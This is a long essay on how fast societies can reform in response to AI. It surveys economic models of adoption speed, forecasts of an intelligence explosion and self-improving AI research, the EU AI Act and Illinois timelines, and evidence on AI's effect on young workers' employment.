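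Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will come. Each year without one makes it less likely, and people learn this whether or not they use the technology. A planner who wants the best outcome for everyone decides when each sector should switch. If the two technologies would be equally productive at the same quality, the rule for a sector is to switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

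The left side is the immediate gain, the difference in quality between the new technology and the old. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is how quickly it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket gives the size of the loss. Its first term is the lost output of the old technology, and its second is the damage beyond what the new technology produces, where δ is damage as a multiple of output. The discount rate ρ is how much less people value income for each year they must wait for it, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

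Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example with illustrative figures. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, the discount rate is 4 per cent, and the initial probability of disaster is 20 per cent. If there is a disaster, it arrives after twenty years on average, half of the sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. After twenty years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come falls to about 8 per cent.

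Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The faster technology should spread more slowly because a sector stuck with a harmful technology suffers a loss that grows every year. The model divides the first year's damage by ρ − g_N, the discount rate minus the new technology's growth rate, so the lasting damage counts as about 71 times the first year's damage at 2.6 per cent growth and 500 times at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth also makes delay less harmful, because a few lost years matter little compared with the large output expected later.

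Faster growth delays adoption in the sectors where a disaster would do the most damage, but not in every sector. With the same figures, the least harmful sector switches under the rule after about nine years when growth is fast and about eighteen when it is slow, because faster growth makes the immediate gain from switching build up sooner. If the damage from a disaster is smaller than the output the technology produces, faster growth calls for faster adoption in every sector, although adoption should still be gradual.

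Firms would adopt the technology too quickly if left alone, since they count only part of the damage. The most harmful sector may also be among the first to adopt, because disinformation, for example, might be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxes that differ by sector, or a "regulatory sandbox" that lets sectors with low potential damage adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. The sandbox resembles piecemeal reform, since it lets one part of the economy change while the rest stays as it is.

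Two assumptions limit how far this applies to an intelligence explosion. First, the new technology must grow more slowly than the discount rate, which is 4 per cent in the example, so the model doesn't cover growth of 20 per cent a year. Second, the planner adds up output over all time, regardless of who is alive to receive it. When the new technology's growth rate is just below the discount rate, a delay of a few decades therefore counts as a small loss, though people who would die or live in poverty during that time might reasonably disagree.

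### When people learn only by trying

Acemoglu and Lensman's most disputed assumption is that evidence about harm arrives with time. Hanemann (1985) had already pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption, since in their model news about the value of the forest comes whether or not anyone develops it. If news comes only from using the technology, the case for waiting can disappear. Christophe Charlier shows this in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* for a project that yields information only to those who commit to it irreversibly, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

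In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that if regulators learn about AI's harms from real use, delaying adoption postpones both discovering them and gaining the benefits. Faster adoption is then generally better, and more so if people can reverse it.

How much we can learn by waiting therefore depends on the kind of harm. Before releasing a model, a laboratory can test whether it gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, and waiting for better tests may reveal a good deal. No laboratory test can settle the earlier question of how AI tutors affect the way children write as adults. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, which seems right for the pathogen but doubtful for the tutors. They also say early adoption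 could help people learn about misuse, but leave this for later work.

Suppose, in the earlier gamble, that the step is irreversible and that waiting reveals nothing because only use produces evidence. The government could approve the technology outright, which is worth 12, or first run a trial at a tenth of full scale. The trial delays the full decision at a cost of 10, loses 12 if the technology is bad, and shows whether the technology is good or bad. The trial is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 12 − 10 = 45.2, almost as much as waiting was worth when time alone produced the answer. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) similarly argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

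This works only if a small trial resembles full use, and the thresholds and delays Goodin and Waldner described are two reasons it may not. The people who run the trial must also be able to end it.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a regulator who does not know how risky developers think their own systems are. Taxes then fail to produce the best outcome, because developers with different private beliefs about the risks respond differently to the same tax. In their solution, the regulator first chooses between releasing a system immediately and experimenting with it in a sandbox, then uses the results of any experiment to decide whether to release or withdraw it. This second decision is useful only if the regulator can still withdraw the system.

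In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), the venture investor Gaurav Tewari reaches a similar conclusion for a single firm. He compares deploying an AI system at once, running a limited pilot, and waiting. Rapid progress gives the firm a reason to put off full deployment, but it can also make a pilot more valuable, because the firm learns things about its own work that it cannot buy later. If the system is modular enough that the firm can replace parts of it cheaply, deploying at once becomes best. Tewari considers the firm's own profits, so we can infer little from his result about harm to other people. But it does show that fast technical progress can occur without irreversible commitment.

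Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents the most general of these models, in which people can learn both from using a technology and from the passage of time. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up the technology, and it can never scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it cares less than society about the harm or gains more than society if things go well. The regulator has to choose a policy without knowing what the firm knows or exactly what it wants.

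Their answer is an "adaptive speed limit", a maximum scale that the regulator sets for each period and revises as evidence arrives. The limit might be 10 this year and rise to 20 next year, but stay at 10 if bad news arrives in the meantime. No other policy they consider guarantees a better result in the worst case.

The proof relies on the firm's bias towards expansion. A firm may stop at 6 when the limit is 10, because it has private evidence of danger or wants to be able to stop there if bad news comes. When a firm that underrates the harm still prefers to go slowly, society benefits from its caution. A speed limit allows this extra caution while preventing the firm from being less careful than the regulator requires. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when there are finitely many levels of scale, the speed limit is the only optimal policy that the regulator would still want to follow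 later. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to change its mind will plan around the change.

Their second reason to limit speed is that it gives people time to reduce the danger through safety research or new institutions. Mitigation may be harder once a technology is in use on a large scale. This is close to the correction-cycle model, except that in their version the regulator slows the growth of the harm before anyone knows how bad it is.

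In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 public call to pause large AI experiments looked premature, since later systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They do not claim that governments should have slowed AI already, and they leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. Their model assumes a penalty so large that no firm breaks the limit, and their argument is much weaker for a technology that people can scale back down.

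### Gradual reform and early reversal

Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland modelled a government choosing the speed and order of its reforms, with the transition from communism in Eastern Europe in mind. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995) compares a "big bang", which introduces every reform at once, with a gradual sequence. In the model, nobody knows in advance whether the reforms will succeed overall, or which individuals will gain or lose from them.

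They found that gradual packages may be easier to start because they can be reversed early. As a made-up example, suppose that a package of two reforms has an even chance of being worth 100, and that if it fails, the government must reverse both reforms at a total loss of 110. Introducing both at once is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 110 = −5, so voters reject it. Now suppose the government introduces one reform first, its results show whether the whole package will work, and reversing it alone means a loss of 30. If the delay reduces the plan's value by 10, the gradual plan is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 25, so voters have reason to accept it.

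The example depends on the first reform being informative. If two reforms work only together, like a new currency and the bank that issues it, reformers may learn nothing from introducing one alone, or may be misled when it fails. Alexander raised this difficulty about intertwined problems. The World Bank economist Sweder van Wijnbergen gave an example in *Should Price Reform Proceed Gradually or in a "Big Bang"?* (1991). He argued that when a government frees prices slowly, traders hoard goods because they expect higher prices later. The resulting shortages make the reform look like a failure, so the government may abandon a good policy on false evidence. He therefore favoured freeing prices all at once.

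Gradual reform does not stay reversible. Dewatripont and Roland also found that the best order of reforms creates groups who benefit from each stage and so support the next. In an earlier version of the paper (1993), they concluded that gradualism may make reforms harder to reverse because investors are more willing to commit money. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, a companion paper, explains that both strategies aim at irreversibility. Supporters of the big bang want to move too fast for the next government to undo the reforms, while gradualists want to build enough support that nobody tries to undo them.

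Popper wanted reforms that people could correct, but many reformers want theirs to last. Galiani, Torre and Torrens model reforms that a later government may attack, and they warn that deliberately making a large reform harder to reverse is a risky way to protect it.

AI creates such supporters without anyone planning it. If a health service tries an AI system for booking appointments, the supplier hires staff, managers close the old call centre, and patients get used to instant replies. After two years these groups may defend the system even if it serves deaf or elderly patients badly. The trial was small and cautious, but it was easy to reverse only for a limited time. To keep the option of early reversal, the health service has to review the trial before it closes the call centre.

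## Forecasts of how much change an intelligence explosion would compress

The growth rates in the cycle model were only illustrative. Nobody has lived through an intelligence explosion, so estimates of its speed are forecasts. The forecast most relevant to piecemeal reform is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that if developers keep scaling AI up, it will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

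### From research effort to a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from research effort, the total amount of thinking that goes into science and technology. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution, grows much faster. The computing power for running models rises about 2.5-fold each year, and the price of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold, so developers can run about 25 times as many copies of an equally able model each year as the year before.

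On this basis they say that AI research effort grows 600 times faster than human effort, which is the ratio of the annual percentage increases, 2,400 per cent and 4 per cent. Measured by doubling time, AI effort still grows about 80 times faster, doubling roughly every eleven weeks while human effort doubles every eighteen years.

Growth in AI research effort makes little difference to science while AI does only a small part of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that within twenty years AI systems will collectively be able to do almost all of the thinking that human researchers do, and possible that this will happen well within ten. From then on, total research effort would grow as fast as AI research effort.

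Making a century of progress in a decade would take far more than ten times the usual effort. Discoveries in almost every field get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working on the same problem at once duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a standard economic growth model and find that total effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. For comparison, human effort growing at 4 per cent a year would rise about fifty-fold over an ordinary century.

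In their conservative case, AI matches human researchers only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and computing power for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their model, that is enough for more than three centuries of progress at the present rate. To allow for the limits that laboratory equipment and slow experiments would place on research, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which the conservative case still exceeds by about a thousand times.

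The margin is so wide that a tenfold error in one of the inputs would not matter much, but a lasting slowdown would matter more. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that research effort would still grow far faster than it does now if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. However, a hundredth of the present growth in AI effort is about 24 per cent a year, which would multiply that effort only about ninefold in ten years, far short of 600-fold.

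They argue that slow experiments need not prevent rapid progress, because researchers could reanalyse old data, simulate some experiments, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on planning the rest. They also point out that progress is an average over all fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine stood still. That may be true, but a century of progress in mathematics would give a labour ministry much less to respond to than a century of progress in robotics. A forecast of average progress is therefore not enough to work out how much a society would have to reform.

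### Faster technology and the same waking hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first non-stop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

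MacAskill and Moorhouse's main point is that technology would speed up while human thought, conversation and learning would not. If people also thought and argued ten times faster, the acceleration would make no difference. They compare the mismatch to living through the past century while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

Official schedules would not speed up by themselves either. In 2020, the American Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. They conclude that institutions, which usually learn by trial and error over human lifetimes, would learn too slowly. They expect advice from AI to help, but not to remove the limits that human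 brains and official schedules impose. This is one reason they want people to settle some choices before an intelligence explosion begins.

These forecasts assume that harms would grow ten times faster while the correction cycle stayed almost the same length, so a society would get one attempt at a problem instead of ten. The assumption about the cycle is safer for steps limited by the speed of human thought than for waiting periods set by law, because a legislature can shorten a notice period within days if it wants to.

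The thought experiment also speeds up events that probably could not have happened so fast. In the compressed version, thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year. Independence movements had to recruit members, win arguments and negotiate, and faster invention would not have let them do this in a tenth of the time. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's own reasoning, social changes that depend on many people's decisions should lag behind technology just as reform does. The changes most likely to keep up with technology are those that need few people's cooperation, such as a government acquiring a weapon it already wants.

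### Whether AI research would sustain its own acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case does not require AI to improve itself, but an intelligence explosion does. AI already does some of the work of developing AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff once copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and how AI agents later began writing entire files.

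Better AI could find better algorithms, which would produce better AI without more chips. This loop would sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled software performance, many times in a row. Otherwise each round would achieve less than the last, and progress would level off. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that the loop would accelerate.

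Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that researchers can check against data. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The condition concerns algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Efficiency accelerates on its own when E is greater than 1, where

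E = a + b × c.

Here a is the effect of existing algorithms on the pace at which people find new ones, b is the effect of AI capability on that pace, and c is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. If E is 1.2, making algorithms 1 per cent better raises the pace of improvement by 1.2 per cent, so growth accelerates. If E is 0.8, growth slows unless people add more researchers or chips. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that Eth and Davidson (2025), among others, found a similar result for AI software when they left out the loop through AI capability. Acceleration would therefore have to come from b × c, the part in which AI does the research.

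They rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1, and estimate two of them. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. The third factor is the rise in research effort from one more point on the index, which must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

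Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If that is right, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. If each point had raised it by 15 per cent, staff would be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

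This result is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. The paper lists an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the loop would sustain itself. Another listed estimate, 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which the value of a point probably rose, so the figure may be higher for the newest models. Two of the paper's nine authors work for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

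A loop might pass the threshold only briefly. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that stage's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, and progress would stall until someone improved the other stage. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) similarly compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples but so far reach only the low-hanging fruit.

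METR tested this on a project whose contributors compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, people had sped up the training 33-fold in 82 steps. Six AI models, starting from a late stage of that work, added only small improvements. The test covers only one heavily optimised task and the models of mid-2026, but the loop should work best on this kind of task because a computer can check every result.

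Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. The loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI might become very good at optimising code and proving theorems while improving slowly at work whose quality is hard to check. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a discovery such as a way for models to learn quickly from few examples could broaden it.

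A broad acceleration would be much harder for reformers. Cunningham and colleagues expect that workers would lose more if jobs changed faster, and that regulators, courts and elections might lag behind. They add that political elites might gain a temporary surge of power and use it to capture institutions. If that happened, reform would remain harder after the acceleration ended, because reformers would have to work through institutions they could no longer correct.

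### Why social effects may lag behind capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may keep rising quickly, but they doubt that society will change at the same speed. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology and the newsletter named after it, they argue that benefits and harms come from using AI, and that many steps separate a laboratory's advance from its effect on society. They still consider AI important, and compare its likely effects to those of electricity and the industrial revolution.

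*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk Narayanan gave at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, divides the spread of AI into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and then organisations, industries and laws adapt. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has not really begun, even in software engineering, which adopted AI early. His example is the electric factory. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed little else, which did not work. The large gains came when they moved power to wherever they needed it and reorganised the building around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers and new labour laws.

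Several figures support the claim that use of AI lags well behind its capabilities. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, according to slides by Narayanan, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. Nearly a decade ago, AI could translate almost as well as people, yet employment of translators has stayed roughly stable.

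Some of the delay comes from the technology itself. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes whether a system succeeds every time on the same task, rose by only five or ten percentage points. A firm can use an assistant that fails unpredictably if an employee checks its work, but it cannot safely let the assistant manage the accounts unsupervised.

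Decades of adaptation would help reformers by leaving time for several attempts at getting the rules right. Narayanan and Kapoor see slow institutions as a reason society will have time to adapt, but MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also say that institutions are slow, see this as the reason society will struggle to cope.

Each side is probably right about different kinds of change. A hospital that wants AI to diagnose patients has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors, and their slowness delays the harm as well as the benefit. A fraudster who clones a woman's voice to ask her parents for money needs nobody's approval, so the parents would be protected only if banks or the police responded within weeks.

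Narayanan and Kapoor partly recognise this. They say that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, and that a new capability can now reach hundreds of millions of people at once, without the gradual rollout that once gave users time to prepare. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw. This approach is close to piecemeal reform.

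Narayanan says his and Kapoor's framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and both admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. But he does not think recursive self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence. A company could claim to have achieved it with a system that merely tries many small variations and keeps the ones that work. Even a much more capable system would have to wait for outside processes such as clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, accepts that AI will spread slowly where safety matters most but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate its eventual impact.

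### Jumps, reversals and anticipation

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the process would not be as smooth as averages such as "ten times faster" or "four decades" suggest. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises scenarios in which AI gradually weakens human control over the economy, culture and politics while society offers no serious opposition, because they include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that slows them down.

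Jedlička thinks that people respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its accounts were sound. Expectations about AI could similarly set off protest movements and counter-movements. Countries would adopt AI at different speeds, and some people would grow attached to it while others turned against it. As a result, a trend might split, reverse or jump. If people's expectation of a technological singularity causes such a sudden break, he calls it a "social singularity".

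Events in the United States give some support to this. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI progress still depends on adding computing power, such opposition could slow it without any national policy.

A jump is harder for reformers to handle than a steady rise, because last year's results are a poor guide to this year's. The model of correction cycles also left out the problem of anticipation. A parliament might face panic about mass unemployment before AI had displaced many workers, and have to choose a remedy for a harm it could not yet observe. Popper feared that rapid change would turn frightened people against openness, and on Jedlička's account the fear could come before the change. However, Jedlička argues mainly from historical analogies and gives no reason to think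 a jump is more likely than a steady rise.

### Which quantity matters for reform

Forecasters disagree even about how fast AI itself will advance. In METR's pilot survey of August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help.

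These numbers are about different events, so nobody can average them into one forecast of how fast society will change.

| Source | What it estimates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technological progress, averaged over all fields | A century in under ten years, likely |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Rise in research effort per point of AI capability | About 9 per cent, with about 15 per cent needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
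| METR's pilot survey | Growth rate of effective compute triples by 2029 | 8 per cent (superforecasters), 20 per cent (experts) |
| Clark | AI able to build its successor by the end of 2028 | 60 per cent |
| Narayanan | Time for organisations and laws to adapt to AI | Decades |

Clark could be right while courts, schools and wages change little for years, if the new system is good mainly at improving software. Even if a tripling is unlikely, as the survey's experts think, society might still face more new harms than it can handle, because people have not yet felt the full effects of existing models.

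Forecasts of social effects also have a worse record than forecasts of technology, at least in one well-known case. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say it was mostly wrong about the direction of social change, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One essay proves little, but the difference makes sense. Computing power has grown steadily for years, so forecasters can extend the trend, but they have no comparable trend for how people will react. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that some writers on advanced AI skip this difficulty and treat AI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

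Whether piecemeal reform can keep up depends on how fast harmful social effects grow. Capability, deployment and adaptation are each useful warnings for some harms and misleading for others. The release of a product that can clone voices is already a warning of fraud, and a government that waited for signs of wider social change would act too late. Officials would learn little about unemployment from a product launch, and more from the share of working hours in which people use AI and the number of beginners firms hire. Neither figure would help them detect effects as slow as those of AI tutors on children's writing.

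## How long laws and regulators take to respond

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of its requirements concern "high-risk" systems, such as software for sifting job applicants or scoring borrowers. The Act also bans a few practices and puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

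| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
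| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products such as toys and lifts apply | 87 |

The proposal took 39 months to become law, and the main high-risk duties will start 40 months after that. Faster voting could therefore have shortened only about half of the wait.

Those duties were originally due in August 2026. According to the law firm CMS, standards and guidance came late and member states were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that companies need the technical standards to show that they comply. Without them, a company selling recruitment software would have had a legal duty but no agreed way to prove it had met it.

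The EU postponed the duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, talks failed on 29 April 2026 and succeeded on 7 May. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU noticed that part of its law would not work on time and changed it within eight months. People waiting for the protections may see this as a retreat, and AI Law Wiki calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. It was also easy to act quickly in this case, because a fixed date forced a decision and the change mostly relieved companies.

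The Omnibus also bans AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Legislators took up the issue after users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised images of real women on a large scale around the start of 2026. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That is eleven months after the Grok scandal and seven and a half years after June 2019, when an app called DeepNude was already turning photographs of women into fake nudes. Journalists reported the harm from the beginning, but EU legislators did not give it priority until it had spread across a large social network.

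Slow legislation had one advantage. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, but legislators were still negotiating it when ChatGPT appeared, so they could add some. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, it would have needed a second law to cover these models. Even so, the Commission could not enforce the new rules until 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

### American state laws

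Illinois legislated much faster. According to Anintent, a website citing NBC News, the state Senate passed SB 315, a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 five days later, on 27 May 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July.

The law takes effect in January 2027, but its main innovation starts in January 2028, when developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must begin hiring an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. The extra year gives companies time to find auditors who meet the law's requirements on competence and conflicts of interest. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature completed its final votes in less than a week,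 but the first audits will begin eighteen months after the governor's signature.

Illinois also had earlier laws in California and New York to build on, so the months its own legislature spent understate how long the idea took to become law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law California passed the following year left audits out, as did New York's. Illinois will therefore require them two years later than California's legislators intended.

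### AI capability over the same years

METR measures AI capability by time horizon, the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, task length is based on staff estimates of how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks. METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

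That is at least a 270-fold rise in three years, or a doubling about every four and a half months. At the same pace, the horizon would double about nine times, a 500-fold rise, in the 40 months between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of its main high-risk duties.

METR warns that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, so the figure for Mythos is only a lower bound. It also warns that the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can work alone. Almost all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. The human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole work instead of running an automatic test.

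*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

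Companies' records of real work give lower figures. In *Research acceleration*, an update from the same month, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark forecasts and such records is widening. Even so, OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is fast compared with the pace of legislation.

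Social harm need not double when AI's capability doubles. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harm depends on how people use AI, and it also depends on how well others can defend themselves. A fraudster who clones voices gains nothing when the time horizon goes from eight hours to sixteen, because the fraud needs only a few seconds of convincing speech. A criminal attacking a hospital's network may fail with a model that can manage most of the steps, then succeed with a slightly better one. A small gain in capability would then cause a large increase in harm, unless the hospital's engineers had used the better model to find the weakness first.

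So the growth of the horizon cannot simply be used as the growth of harm in the cycle model. Suppose a correction cycle lasts 44 months, the time the EU took to get from ChatGPT to enforceable rules, and harm becomes irreparable at a thousand times its original size. The EU would complete no cycles in time if harm doubled every four months, but five if it doubled every two years.

### Finding out what AI has done

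Officials have to know what is happening before they can respond, and much of the evidence is inside companies. Four METR researchers, who had access only because Anthropic allowed it, spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026 to find out how far AI was speeding up its research. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this conclusion. The researchers disclosed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

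Better access would not settle questions about AI's effects on society, as a dispute over young workers in the United States shows, even though its participants have excellent data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of workers and found no general loss of jobs. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations whose tasks AI can most readily do, and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier.

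Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks, and experienced workers showed no similar gap. This fits the idea that AI is taking over beginners' work, but the researchers do not claim to have shown a cause.

Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler think remote work explains much of the decline. It makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms have less reason to hire them. This complicates research because the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Software developers rank near the top on both measures, and electricians near the bottom.

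*The Broken Ladder* (2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Considered alone, exposure to AI predicted a fall of about five percentage points by 2025 in the share of new hires going to juniors in highly exposed occupations, relative to barely exposed ones. Remote work alone predicted a similar fall. When the paper considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

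The timing offers some support to both sides. The newsletter Forked Lightning notes that the share of juniors among new hires began to fall in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed young workers had only returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the later decline took them below it. They also report that the gap remains after controlling for remote work and interest rates, but concede that it shrinks when they account for education and that national surveys show a smaller gap.

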